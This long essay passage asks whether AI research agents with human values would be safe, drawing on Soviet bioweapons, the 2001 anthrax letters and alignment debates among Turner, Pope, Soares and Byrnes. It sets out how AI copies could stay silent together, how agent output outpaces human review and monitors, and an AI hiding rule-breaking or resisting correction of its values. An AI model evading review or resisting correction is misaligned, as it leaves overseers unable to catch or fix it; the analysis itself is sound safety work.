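Biopreparat was a Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, put its staff at about 40,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* (2003) says he supervised 32,000 people at 40 facilities. The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons work when it signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* points out.

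Nobody has confirmed that the Soviet Union used the resulting weapons in war. The programme's best-known victims died in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that did not belong to Biopreparat. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true figure is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

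These scientists had colleagues, funders, laws and reputations to think about, and nearly all of these encouraged the work. The state's leaders wanted the weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the Communist Party leadership and the military made the main decisions in such secrecy that even Biopreparat's managers did not know about them. Biologists had their own reasons to take part. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and some scientists "played the military card" to get support for genetic engineering. Earlier, under Stalin, the secret police had arrested many microbiologists to use their expertise cheaply, and some of them willingly kept working at the same institutions after their release.

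It is hard to believe that 9,000 scientists and engineers all lacked ordinary human concern. Alibek told PBS that he had been "a strong supporter of this program", and he said in the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that he had strongly believed the United States had one too. In 1991 he toured the abandoned American sites and concluded that he had been wrong. He says that a general had threatened to fire subordinates who found no evidence of an American programme, but that he refused to report any and resigned within weeks. He then moved to the United States.

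This is Alibek's own account, and he had reasons to make himself look good. But it fits a man who cared about his country and believed he was protecting it. He had values, but they did not extend to the people his weapons would have killed. The planners may have cared about even fewer people. When Frontline asked about the danger to Russians, Alibek said that in his opinion nobody cared, since the weapons were meant for total war.

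Rivals did more than any other restraint to end the programme. Scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 revealed how large it was, and from 1989 the United States and Britain pressed Moscow to open its facilities. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the programme existed and ordered its dismantling, though Zilinskas believes that parts of it continue.

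Personal ties may have prevented a second disaster. Thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay in the 1990s, and Iran reportedly offered some of them up to $5,000 a month, at a time when senior scientists were owed about $100 a month. Most refused. Issues in Science and Technology attributes the small number who emigrated partly to scientists' reluctance to leave family and friends. That reluctance protected strangers abroad but had little to do with concern for them.

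### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to two American senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

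The department traced the anthrax genetically to a flask that Ivins kept. A committee of scientists later reviewed that work at the FBI's request and found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask, but thought the FBI had not ruled out other sources, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Its vice chair, David Relman, said in KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) that the evidence supported a link but "did not definitively demonstrate such a relationship". The committee did not judge anyone's guilt. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on circumstantial evidence, such as his late nights alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted.

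Even if the department was right, it is unclear what went wrong with his values. Investigators believed he feared the end of the anthrax vaccine programme, on which he had worked for more than twenty years, and the programme did revive after the attacks. That motive would mean he put his work ahead of strangers' lives. But the department also describes serious mental illness and quotes court papers in which a therapist wrote that an earlier psychiatrist had considered him homicidal and "sociopathic". That would suggest a more basic lack of concern for others. The first letters told readers to take penicillin, so the sender may have wanted to frighten people more than to kill them.

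The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters could post only a few envelopes, and about 10,000 people at risk of exposure took preventive antibiotics. Surveillance did much less to limit the harm. If Bruce Ivins was guilty, his employer had trusted him with the material and nobody stopped him from working alone with it. Investigators needed seven years and more than 10,000 interviews to conclude that he was responsible. Their suspicion of another scientist, Steven Hatfill, became public before they cleared him.

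Institutions restrain individuals, but they can also organise thousands of decent people to do something terrible. The anthrax case is the only one of the three in which, on the government's account, a scientist acted without a group's support. Aum Shinrikyo's attack injured far more people, and Biopreparat could have killed more than either attack.

### Whether power changes how people treat others

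The people in the three cases had limited power. If restraints disappeared, it would matter whether human values could survive without them, and psychologists have tried to test this in the laboratory.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had people play games for real money in which a leader decided how much everyone received. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options. A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having power.

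Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found a more hopeful result in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour in people for whom being moral was not an important part of their identity, and with less selfish behaviour in people for whom it was. This evidence suggests that power gives people more room to act on the values they already have.

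Other findings in this field have not held up. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled a time when they had power were worse at taking another person's point of view. When asked to draw an E on their foreheads, they more often drew it so that it looked right to them but backwards to anyone facing them. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment at about twenty sites for *Many Labs 3* (2016) and did not find the effect.

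All of these experiments involve small sums or brief exercises, and the participants knew they would soon be ordinary people again. None of them could escape the law or outlive their rivals. The experiments are a reason to doubt that decent behaviour under normal restraints guarantees decent behaviour without those restraints, but they can't show how much a person's behaviour would change if they had power over the whole world.

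### Restraints on researchers that can be copied

An AI researcher may differ from a human one in important ways even if they have the same values. Developers can run many copies of it at once, the copies can work much faster than people, and they don't die or retire.

Copying weakens the protection that comes from needing colleagues. Suppose a harmful project needs n people, and each of them has a probability p of refusing to take part and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does so is

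(1 − p)^n

Identical copies given the same information would tend to make the same decision. In the extreme case they all refuse or none does, and the chance of silence is 1 − p however many there are. For p = 0.05, the figures are:

| Number needed | Chance of silence, independent people | Chance of silence, identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
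| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.95 |

Real colleagues are not independent either. If each of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers had independently had a one in 13,000 chance of exposing it, there would have been about an even chance that someone did. Yet the organisation kept its full scale secret for more than a decade, because its staff shared loyalties and fears. Human groups lie between the two columns, and copies of one AI probably lie closer to the right-hand one. Developers could reduce this problem by having different models check each other, provided the models do not share faults.

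AI agents' speed and numbers also make their work harder to review. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites a report that Anthropic systems have already run thousands of agents in parallel on alignment research. He estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of that output. He projects that growth in computing power would reduce this share to about one millionth within four years.

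If those people picked passages at random, and a harmful act left traces in ten passages, they would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing at least one. The act would have to leave traces in nearly 7,000 passages to give them an even chance. Automatic monitors can direct people to suspicious passages, for example by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. But models don't always write down their actual reasoning, and some newer designs reason in a form people can't read. Lermen also expects human reviewers to stop double-checking once the first few batches of work turn out fine.

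This comparison may be slightly unfair to AI, since nobody reads a human scientist's thoughts. Reviewers see only finished papers and a few plans. That is usually enough because human scientists are slow, need many helpers and can't do much damage between reviews. An AI workforce without those limits would need far closer review than people do.

Law and reputation would mostly restrain AIs through the people in charge of them. A court can't imprison a model, but it can punish a company that runs one recklessly, and the company can then shut the model down. Because a model can be copied, developers can test the same system in thousands of staged situations, which nobody could do to a human scientist, and if one copy misbehaves they have reason to withdraw all of them. Some of these restraints could be stronger for AIs than for people, as long as the tests resemble real situations and the system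 can't prevent its own withdrawal.

Roughly equal rivals are harder to replace. Lermen combines two trends to show how fast AI developers' resources are growing. The physical computing power available to them doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight. Multiplying the two gives what he calls effective compute. Since growth rates add, its doubling time in months, T, satisfies

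1/T = 1/7 + 1/8

so T is about 3.7 months. If two developers are on this same path, a lead of six months means about three times the effective compute. If AI research sped up until the doubling time was one month, the same lead would mean 64 times as much. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited hardware or a shortage of new ideas could prevent growth of this kind. If they don't, a small lead could leave the front-runner's systems with no equals, and the kind of outside pressure that Britain and the United States put on the Soviet Union would be much less effective.

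### What this does to the shared-values reply

The restraints on scientists strengthen the shared-values objection to the safe-scientist analogy. Every scientist observed so far has had a human brain and upbringing, but has also been slow, mortal and dependent on other people. An AI with human values could still lack those limits. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a perfect copy of the researcher Alice would be safe. Human history supports this claim for one Alice in an ordinary laboratory, but gives much weaker support for 10,000 Alices who work at high speed, agree about nearly everything and have no rivals.

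The same facts weaken the reply that scientists are safe because they share human values. Some scientists care little about others and still do no great harm, while people in Aum Shinrikyo and Biopreparat who probably did care about others worked on weapons of mass murder. Shared values are therefore not always necessary or sufficient for safety.

Someone who doubts that an AI can have human values could therefore try to rebuild the restraints. If half of a research AI's attempts at catastrophe would succeed, it could make no more than one attempt in 500,000 careers' worth of work to match a scientist's one-in-a-million risk. If restraints cut its chance of success to one in 1,000, one attempt in 1,000 careers' worth of work would give the same risk. That standard is much easier to meet, and it doesn't require the AI to have human motives.

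Rebuilding these restraints for AIs is most practical while the AIs are weaker than the people and machines that monitor them. Developers would have to limit what the systems can access, use independent models as checks, and keep the work slow enough for people to review. Each measure gives up some of the speed and scale that make automated research attractive, so a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to relax it.

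## The argument that human value formation shows aligned intelligence is possible

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that some people care about others for their own sake. Optimists about AI find this encouraging. Their existence-proof argument is that people who care about others show that someone could make an aligned general intelligence, and it goes like this:

1. Some people are generally intelligent and care about the welfare of others.
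2. A physical process, made up of genes, learning and upbringing, gave them those values.
3. Whatever a physical process has done is possible, and people can study how it happened.
4. So it is possible to make a general intelligence that cares about people, and human development is a good place to look for the method.

Turner made this case in 2022, crediting Pope with the habit of asking how people deal with an alignment problem before theorising about it. His example was a well-known exercise in which researchers try to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because it has an exact definition (carbon atoms each bonded to four others), and they reasoned about idealised programs with unlimited computing power. Turner objected that this problem may have no neat solution. But some people do care about diamonds, just as people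 care about dogs or friends, so there must be a true account of how they came to care about these things.

Turner asks readers to imagine an alien whose people solved alignment long ago. The alien has forgotten how they did it, but leaves behind a few billion working examples. Any sensible researcher would study them, even without knowing whether the method would work on smarter minds. He thinks alignment researchers are in the same position with human beings.

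The argument doesn't require anyone to copy a brain or repeat human evolution. The principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton. Turner wanted to understand human value formation well enough to choose what an AI system cares about. He didn't argue that AI will turn out well because people did, and he allowed that human brains may have special features without which quite different values would develop.

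Byrnes gives a more modest version in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He argues that AIs with sufficiently human-like motives can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds if people can't. He adds that nobody yet knows what code would produce good prosocial motives.

### Four claims of increasing strength

People use the existence of caring humans to support at least four claims:

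- (a) A mind can be generally intelligent and care about others.
- (b) A fairly simple reward function combined with learning can produce such a mind.
- (c) The methods AI developers use now are likely to produce one.
- (d) Such a mind would stay safe as it became more powerful.

One kind and intelligent person is enough to show that such a mind can exist. Anyone who denies that a machine could have such a mind would have to argue that brains can do something no machine can, and the pessimists in this debate don't argue that. Soares has described alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, roughly as difficult as problems humanity has dealt with before. He is pessimistic because so few people work on what he considers the hard parts and they may have so little time.

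The claim about simple rewards has moderate support. Shard theory and Byrnes's account both explain how a few innate rewards could lead a child to care about particular people, but nobody has confirmed either account in detail. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain's innate teaching signals as much more diverse, elaborate and species-specific than the reward functions in today's AI. Culture may also contribute. A commenter on one of Turner's essays argued that human values come from a long process of social construction, and that people learn them largely through language. If so, a child raised with the right rewards but no culture might not grow up kind.

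The remaining claims are about how reliable the process is and how long its results last. We need to know what people are supposed to be aligned with before we can judge either.

### Whether "aligned with human values" says anything

In the discussion around *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, Sharmake Farah argued that the brain's innate reward system works very well as an alignment method. He said that by about age 25 it has closely aligned people with the values it instils, such as empathy for their own group. The post's title now includes a note that he doesn't endorse that version.

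A critic replied that this was a tautology. We infer both the reward system's "intended" values and the values people end up with from how people behave, so the two are bound to match. The critic compared this to a magician who asks someone to pick a card, looks at it, and announces that it is the card he meant them to pick.

Farah answered that he also had evidence from brain research and machine learning. He suggested that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood the reward system could have predicted that people today would care about their own group, love their children and want revenge. Such a prediction, if successful, would answer the objection because it would specify the target before anyone looked at the result. But nobody was able to make it, and Byrnes's account of social rewards, for example, started from behaviour he wanted to explain. The critic also thought the reward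 system was unlikely to contain the whole target, since genes don't need to encode anything the environment reliably supplies.

A related worry is that people decide afterwards which of their values were the real ones. Before reliable contraception, wanting sex and wanting children went together for many people. Their descendants separated the two and mostly feel that they have kept their true values. People surveyed beforehand might have disagreed widely about whether such a separation would preserve those values.

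The tautology objection refutes the claim that people are reliably aligned with human values. It doesn't refute the claim that caring minds are possible, because we can say what is good for one person without knowing what another person values. To avoid the tautology, anyone who calls people aligned has to name a target that doesn't depend on the values people turned out to have. The usual candidates are genetic fitness, the wishes of parents and society, and the welfare of other people.

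### Genetic fitness

Natural selection built the human brain, so some people ask how well humans serve their genetic fitness, roughly how well their genes spread, including through relatives. Soares reads the answer as a warning. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and both behaviors spread their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than calculating how to spread their genes.

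Soares expects something similar in AI at what he calls a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond the situations its training covered. He thinks its good behaviour will not extend with them, because many kinds of training push a system towards effective reasoning, which is much the same whatever the goal, and nothing comparable pushes it towards its makers' goals.

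*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) offers some tests of what people care about. Most people would refuse to have their enjoyment of beautiful scenery replaced with a mechanism that served their fitness more efficiently. Most parents would still love their children if the children moved into silicon bodies and no longer had any genes. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* makes the same point about food. Human taste buds suit a world of near-starvation, but people now use them in a world full of cheap chocolate.

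Jacob Cannell disagrees in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He thinks only the final result matters, and he estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. There are about eight billion people despite contraception. He argues that if intelligence usually broke the link between brains and reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent, stopped having children and died out. He adds that some people consciously want many descendants, and that their genes would spread if everyone else's drives failed. One commenter supported him by noting that the world fertility rate was then about 2.3 children per woman, above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

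The absence of ruins is weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, no other species has reached the same stage, so we have only one case, and we could not be here to observe it if it had failed early. Cannell acknowledges this selection effect.

The score is also a problem, because natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations as such. A commenter gave an example of this, to which I have added illustrative numbers.

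Suppose a population would otherwise replace itself exactly. Carriers of a certain gene leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms everybody, and the harm grows with p, the share of the population that carries it:

non-carrier's offspring = 1 − 0.2p

carrier's offspring = 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p)

Carriers always leave 5% more successors than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. But each individual then leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 successors, so the population shrinks by 16% a generation. After ten generations, about 17% of it is left.

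Cannell replied that selection also operates between groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. His critic answered that selection between species is far weaker, and that choosing the measure after seeing the outcome rules out misalignment by definition. The critic seems right, but Cannell still has a fair point against careless versions of the analogy. The AI disaster that pessimists fear would leave people with nothing they value, whereas human brains have so far been very good at helping human genes spread. But birth rates are lowest in many of the countries where people have the most choice, so this success may partly reflect how little choice people used to have.

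A third view is that genetic fitness was never the target of selection. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100 moths, with the pale version making up 60% of their colour genes. The breeder uses every moth with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none, which raises the pale version's share to 67.5%. Each original pale copy leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark one leaves 32.5. These averages are the two versions' fitness, and they measure how strongly the breeder selected for paleness, which was the target.

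On this view, natural selection favoured a changing list of traits, such as love of children and sexual jealousy, and people still have them. The link between sex and babies was not simple even before contraception. People have always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide, and foragers have tended to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are more useful. The essay concludes that an AI trained steadily towards one target might stick to it better than people have stuck to theirs.

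This answers the condom example well, but it's easy to fill in the list of selected traits by looking at what people want now. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but thinks this makes matters worse, because an AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as goals, and might not care about them anyway.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks the whole argument about fitness tells us little about AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, then die, and nearly everything they learned is lost. Selection only slightly changes the genes that set up the next generation's learning. AI training changes what the system itself has learned, so it is more like one person's childhood. He matches the parts as follows:

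| What it does | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores skills and habits | Connections between brain cells | Weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
| Deals with the present situation | Brain activity | Activations, the network's passing internal signals |

Pope illustrates his argument with ice cream, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of evolution's failure to control what people want. Pope sees a prehistoric hunter and a modern child as separate learners with different experiences. The child likes ice cream because she ate some and her innate circuits rewarded her for it. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for doing bad things. He admits that this isn't easy, partly because AI reward functions are often learned themselves, and nobody knows exactly what they reward. He also notes that evolution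 could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, since they had no concept of it, whereas an AI trained on human writing will have a concept of human values.

Pope's critics accept some of his argument but want to keep the evolution analogy. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that a case can still be cited after it has been fully explained, and that a rule against doing so would exclude most historical comparisons. Another critic compares evolution to the whole field of AI research, which tries many training methods and keeps those that work. On this view, an AI's values could differ both from what scored well in training and from what its designers intended.

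Pope is right that a lifetime of learning resembles a training run more closely than evolution does. This weakens Soares's warning and Cannell's optimism equally, since both rely on evolution as evidence.

Turner extends the lifetime comparison in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*. People mostly don't value the reward signals in their own brains, so he calls human values a failure of alignment with the human reward system that has happened billions of times. He welcomes this failure because an AI that cared mainly about its reward would not care about people. He also calls learning from reward "the single known method for producing human-compatible values".

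But if learners don't end up valuing the reward itself, a developer can't tell from the reward function alone what a system will value. The developer would first have to work out how rewards turn into values, which is the research Turner wants. People don't always avoid valuing reward itself, either. Many become addicted to drugs, which looks a lot like wanting to act on the reward system directly.

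The human case gives only limited support to the claim that current methods are likely to work. One kind of learner, with a human brain and a human childhood, often comes to care about others, but we can't infer from this how often a different learner with different rewards would do so.

### Parents and society

If training is like childhood, developers are roughly like parents and teachers, who choose some of a child's experiences and reward behavior they like. People end up only partly aligned with their parents' wishes. Children usually learn their parents' language and many of their manners, but they may reject their parents' religion or politics. Developers might do better than parents, who don't control a child's innate rewards.

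A result that parents consider good might still worry a developer, because a well-raised adult is decent but independent and would not let her parents rewrite her values. Turner points out that humans are the only intelligent minds known to have wanted to be corrigible and helpful to each other. They do accept correction from people they trust, but usually within limits.

People also follow society's rules partly because they depend on each other. One critic of Turner and Pope suggested that a strong and healthy person has a reason to support the principle that everyone counts equally, because they may fall ill one day. The principle then also protects people who were never strong. An AI that didn't expect to become weak would lack that reason.

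Soares considers a more hopeful version of this idea, in which an AI surrounded by others who reward trustworthiness learns to be fair and honest, as people did. He calls this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human niceness comes from, but defers his argument for that claim. The hope is more reasonable while the AI still needs the others. Alignment with a society is also only as good as that society's aims, as the scientists at Biopreparat showed.

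### The welfare of other people

The argument is strongest when the target is concern for other people's welfare. Toddlers help strangers without reward, and many adults make sacrifices for people who can't repay them. But human concern is uneven, and some people have very little of it.

Suppose AI training worked exactly as reliably as human development. Taking the lower estimate of psychopathy, 1.2%, as the failure rate, q in the earlier example would be 0.988. If u is 0.9, the AI's risk is then

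0.001 × 0.988 + 0.9 × 0.012 ≈ 0.012

or about twelve times that of a researcher with human values. If u is 0.01, the risk is only about a tenth higher than the researcher's. The comparison is rough, and it leaves out copying, since a thousand copies of one AI would probably all share the same fault.

Defenders of the existence-proof argument reply that nobody has to settle for the average person. Picking the most caring person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, since halving a group of 1,024 ten times leaves one person. They argue that if so little selection makes a visible difference, there is probably room to go much further. That seems plausible, but it requires a way to measure how much a system cares, because selecting for the appearance of caring could produce a system that is merely good at pretending.

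#### Caring about the less powerful

The claim that a caring mind stays safe as it gains power has the least support. Turner and Pope's critics point out that humans have enormous power over animals, and many people who are fond of animals still eat them. The critics also doubt that someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent would grow up to care much about others, and at least one defender of the argument agreed.

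Defenders respond by pointing to parents, who have almost complete power over their babies and usually love them. Some people also give up meat for the sake of animals they will never meet. One defender, a vegan, suspected that their own concern for animals came from parental instinct, since animals seemed to matter in the same way as children. These cases show that concern for others can survive a large difference in power. But Hamilton's rule explains why selection would favour love of one's own children, and the treatment of farm animals suggests that concern for strangers of another species is much less dependable.

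No one has watched a single human mind become vastly more capable, either. Soares expects slight differences between an AI's goals and ours to matter more as its power grows, because the best possible world by one standard may look terrible by a similar one. For example, a person who loves sweetness and a person who loves fruit make similar choices in an orchard but different ones in a sweet factory.

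Turner takes the argument that a caring person would refuse a pill that made murder seem more acceptable and applies it to AI. A system that came to care early in its training about producing bananas would have a reason to steer its later training so that it kept caring about them. He calls this argument reasonably strong but not airtight. However, the same reasoning applies to bad values, and an AI that protected slightly wrong values would resist its developers' attempts to correct them. The argument is therefore reassuring only if the early values are good enough to keep.

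### What the argument grants to the shared-values reply

The existence-proof argument rests on the main point of the shared-values reply, that people's concern for others makes them safer, even though it sounds like a rebuttal. The optimist adds that developers could give an AI similar concern, perhaps without much difficulty. In the numerical example, this is an argument for a high q, but it provides no evidence that u is low.

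So the argument can't show that a research AI would be safe without alignment, and its supporters don't use it that way. In 2023 Pope put the chance of AI doom at around 5%, far below Yudkowsky's estimate, but he was still working on how to guide the formation of values in AI systems. Turner wanted to study human values because he thought doing so would help researchers solve the alignment problem.

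An optimist could still hope that ordinary training will produce concern for people without any special effort. Even then, the AI would be safe because it was aligned with people's welfare.

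## Whether AI training can reproduce what formed human values

The existence-proof argument would be most useful if developers could reproduce something like human value formation in a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone is close to doing so, because they think human kindness depended on a series of accidents in the history of one family of apes. They make this case in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

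### Kindness as an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a guess about why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe, though they expect the real history to be more complicated. Our ancestors lived among allies and rivals and needed to predict what they would do. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain much like the others'. So they evolved a shortcut, which was to pretend to be another person and use their own brain to work out what that person would think. The pretence was never fully separate from their own feelings, so imagining another person's pain hurt a little.

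They argue that an AI can't take this shortcut in the same way, because it has no toes, feels no pain, and doesn't start with a brain like those of the people around it. It has to learn about people from scratch, as beings unlike itself, and it can do so without another person's pain ever becoming bad for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think timing mattered too. In humans, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill, perhaps because these feelings evolved before anyone could reason explicitly about whom to help. A species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might have calculated relatedness and helped only its kin. Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the Christian belief that God made all human beings with part of the decline of slavery, and they are not sure people would have reached the same view another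 way. They would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think kindness is much less likely still in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems.

For the same reason, they don't think anyone can simply raise an AI like a child. Human upbringing works on human brains, and a different kind of mind would respond differently to each lesson. The studies of twins and adopted children are consistent with this, since every child in them had the innate part. They don't show what a good upbringing would do for a learner without it.

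This is a strong argument against expecting kindness to come automatically with intelligence, but a weaker one against trying to build it in. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that building it in doesn't look impossible in theory. They expect that researchers would find ways to make it easier if they had many decades and unlimited attempts, but they don't think anyone will get either.

### Aeroplanes and robot arms

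In 2022 a critic told Turner that it was hopelessly naive to rely on empathy or social rewards, because AI won't undergo the evolutionary pressures that produced them in people. Turner replied that, by the same reasoning, aeroplanes couldn't fly, since nobody subjected them to evolutionary pressure for flight. His logic is right, because an engineer needs to know how a wing works but not why birds evolved wings.

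Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could predict people and work with them without the feelings that people use to do so. They compare this to a robot arm, which can be made of metal and powered by electricity, though someone who had seen only biological arms might expect it to need soft skin and blood.

Both comparisons can be correct, because aeroplanes share lift with birds but not feathers. Turner's argument requires concern for others to be like lift, the result of principles that apply to many kinds of learner. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is more like blood, which an arm needs only if it is built in one particular way. But people want an AI to care about them, whereas nobody wants a robot arm to have blood. The robot arm is therefore a good reason to think that kindness won't appear as a by-product of ability, but it gives little reason to think that developers couldn't add it on purpose.

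The history of flight supports Turner only weakly. Wilbur Wright said he had watched birds roll by changing the angle of their wing tips, and he and his brother Orville went on to build a glider with wings that twisted. But about forty years after their first flight, Orville denied that they had learned anything useful from birds. Another of Turner's critics compared his proposal to announcing that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but useless until somebody finds a way to extract it. Turner's reply leaves the project viable, but it will succeed only if researchers find a mechanism that works in machines.

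### Byrnes on three kinds of AI

Byrnes thinks the answer depends on what kind of system AGI turns out to be. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he considers language models, reinforcement learners and the idealised agents of decision theory.

#### Language models

A language model learns by predicting what people wrote, so it picks up human social behaviour by imitation, including much of the behaviour that Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward, humans' innate reward for real or imagined approval. Many people see this as a reason for hope. Pessimists answer that the behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AGI.

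Imitation can copy people's behaviour without copying what sustains it. According to Byrnes, people stay considerate because being considerate keeps producing small rewards. A language model can stay considerate without such rewards while its weights are fixed. But developers give their models a great deal of further training, which changes the weights, so it matters whether good behaviour survives training on other things.

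#### Reinforcement learners

Byrnes expects AGI to be a reinforcement learner that works somewhat like a brain, and he says LeCun and the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect something similar. Such a system would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one into the reward function. Nearly all reward functions in the research literature are what he calls "behaviorist", meaning they depend on what the system does and what happens in the world, not on what the system is thinking.

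*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains the danger. An AI in a laboratory breaks a rule in some small, deniable way, and nobody notices. It gets what it wanted, and training strengthens whatever led to the reward. Over time, the AI learns that breaking rules when nobody is watching is generally a good idea, and it moves on to worse things.

Byrnes contrasts this with his own reaction to a series of imaginary offers. An all-powerful being offers to protect 100,000 people from HIV if he puts a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien. He accepts. The offers get worse every day, until the being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but he still refuses, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

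A simple calculation shows why this difference grows with ability. Suppose that breaking a rule earns an AI an extra reward g, and that people catch it with probability d and then impose a penalty P. With a behaviourist reward function, breaking the rule pays whenever

g > dP

If the reward function also responds to the thought of doing harm, with a penalty s, breaking the rule pays only when

g > dP + s

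Suppose the gain from breaking a rule (g) is 1, the penalty for being caught (P) is 20, and the penalty that the non-behaviourist system incurs whether or not it is caught (s) is 1.5. If the AI has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty from being caught is 2, so either kind of system does better by keeping the rule. If the AI becomes good enough at hiding to cut that chance to 1%, this expected penalty falls to 0.2. The behaviourist system now gains by breaking the rule, while the other still loses because its total expected penalty is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, which is more than the gain of 1.

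People keep caring about the suffering of absent strangers, even though experience could teach them that it never does them any harm. According to Byrnes, this is because the brain updates its learned detector for people only when its inherited sensors register an actual person, so people can't unlearn compassion from experiences with no one else around.

Copying this would require programmers to decide what should count as a person and when the system should stop adjusting its desires. Byrnes argues that if an AI's desires keep adjusting to the reward function, it will end up exploiting every flaw in that function. If they stop adjusting, the AI may be left with whatever desires it had at the time, and may apply them strangely once its understanding of the world changes. He offers no solution. He also warns that rewarding thoughts may not help, since curiosity is such a reward and makes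 the problem worse.

Even if researchers knew how to write Approval Reward as code, it might not work the same way in an AI, because an AI doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society. A company racing its competitors might also decide not to use it.

#### Idealised agents

Some theorists study agents that choose whatever leads to the outcome they rank highest. Byrnes thinks that, under the usual assumptions, such an agent can't have Approval Reward. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting that, because the wanting leads to the cure. Its desires about its own desires therefore follow from its goal, and it has a reason to resist anyone who would change that goal before cancer is cured. In people, the reward function responds to the wanting itself, which is why someone can crave sweets and wish they didn't.

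Byrnes thinks this also explains how people carry out long plans. An 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor has never been one. He thinks the student goes to chemistry class mostly because it brings pride now, since people the student admires would approve. If he is right, scientists' long projects also depend on approval, and most would find it hard to spend years on a plan that all their friends and heroes would despise. An AI that planned directly from outcomes could do the same research without that restraint.

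Approval Reward would not make a machine predictable, though. People sometimes use reflection to fight urges they are ashamed of, and can change a lot as a result. Byrnes expects an AI with a similar reward to change at least as much, because it would have more ways to modify itself.

### Pretraining as endowment

Most of the recent experiments are on language models. These models go through pretraining, a long stage of predicting text, and then through shorter stages that turn them into useful assistants. Pretraining is a little like what a person is born with, since it determines what later training starts from. The comparison is loose because pretraining is itself a kind of learning. Developers can also choose what goes into pretraining, which gives it a practical advantage over heredity.

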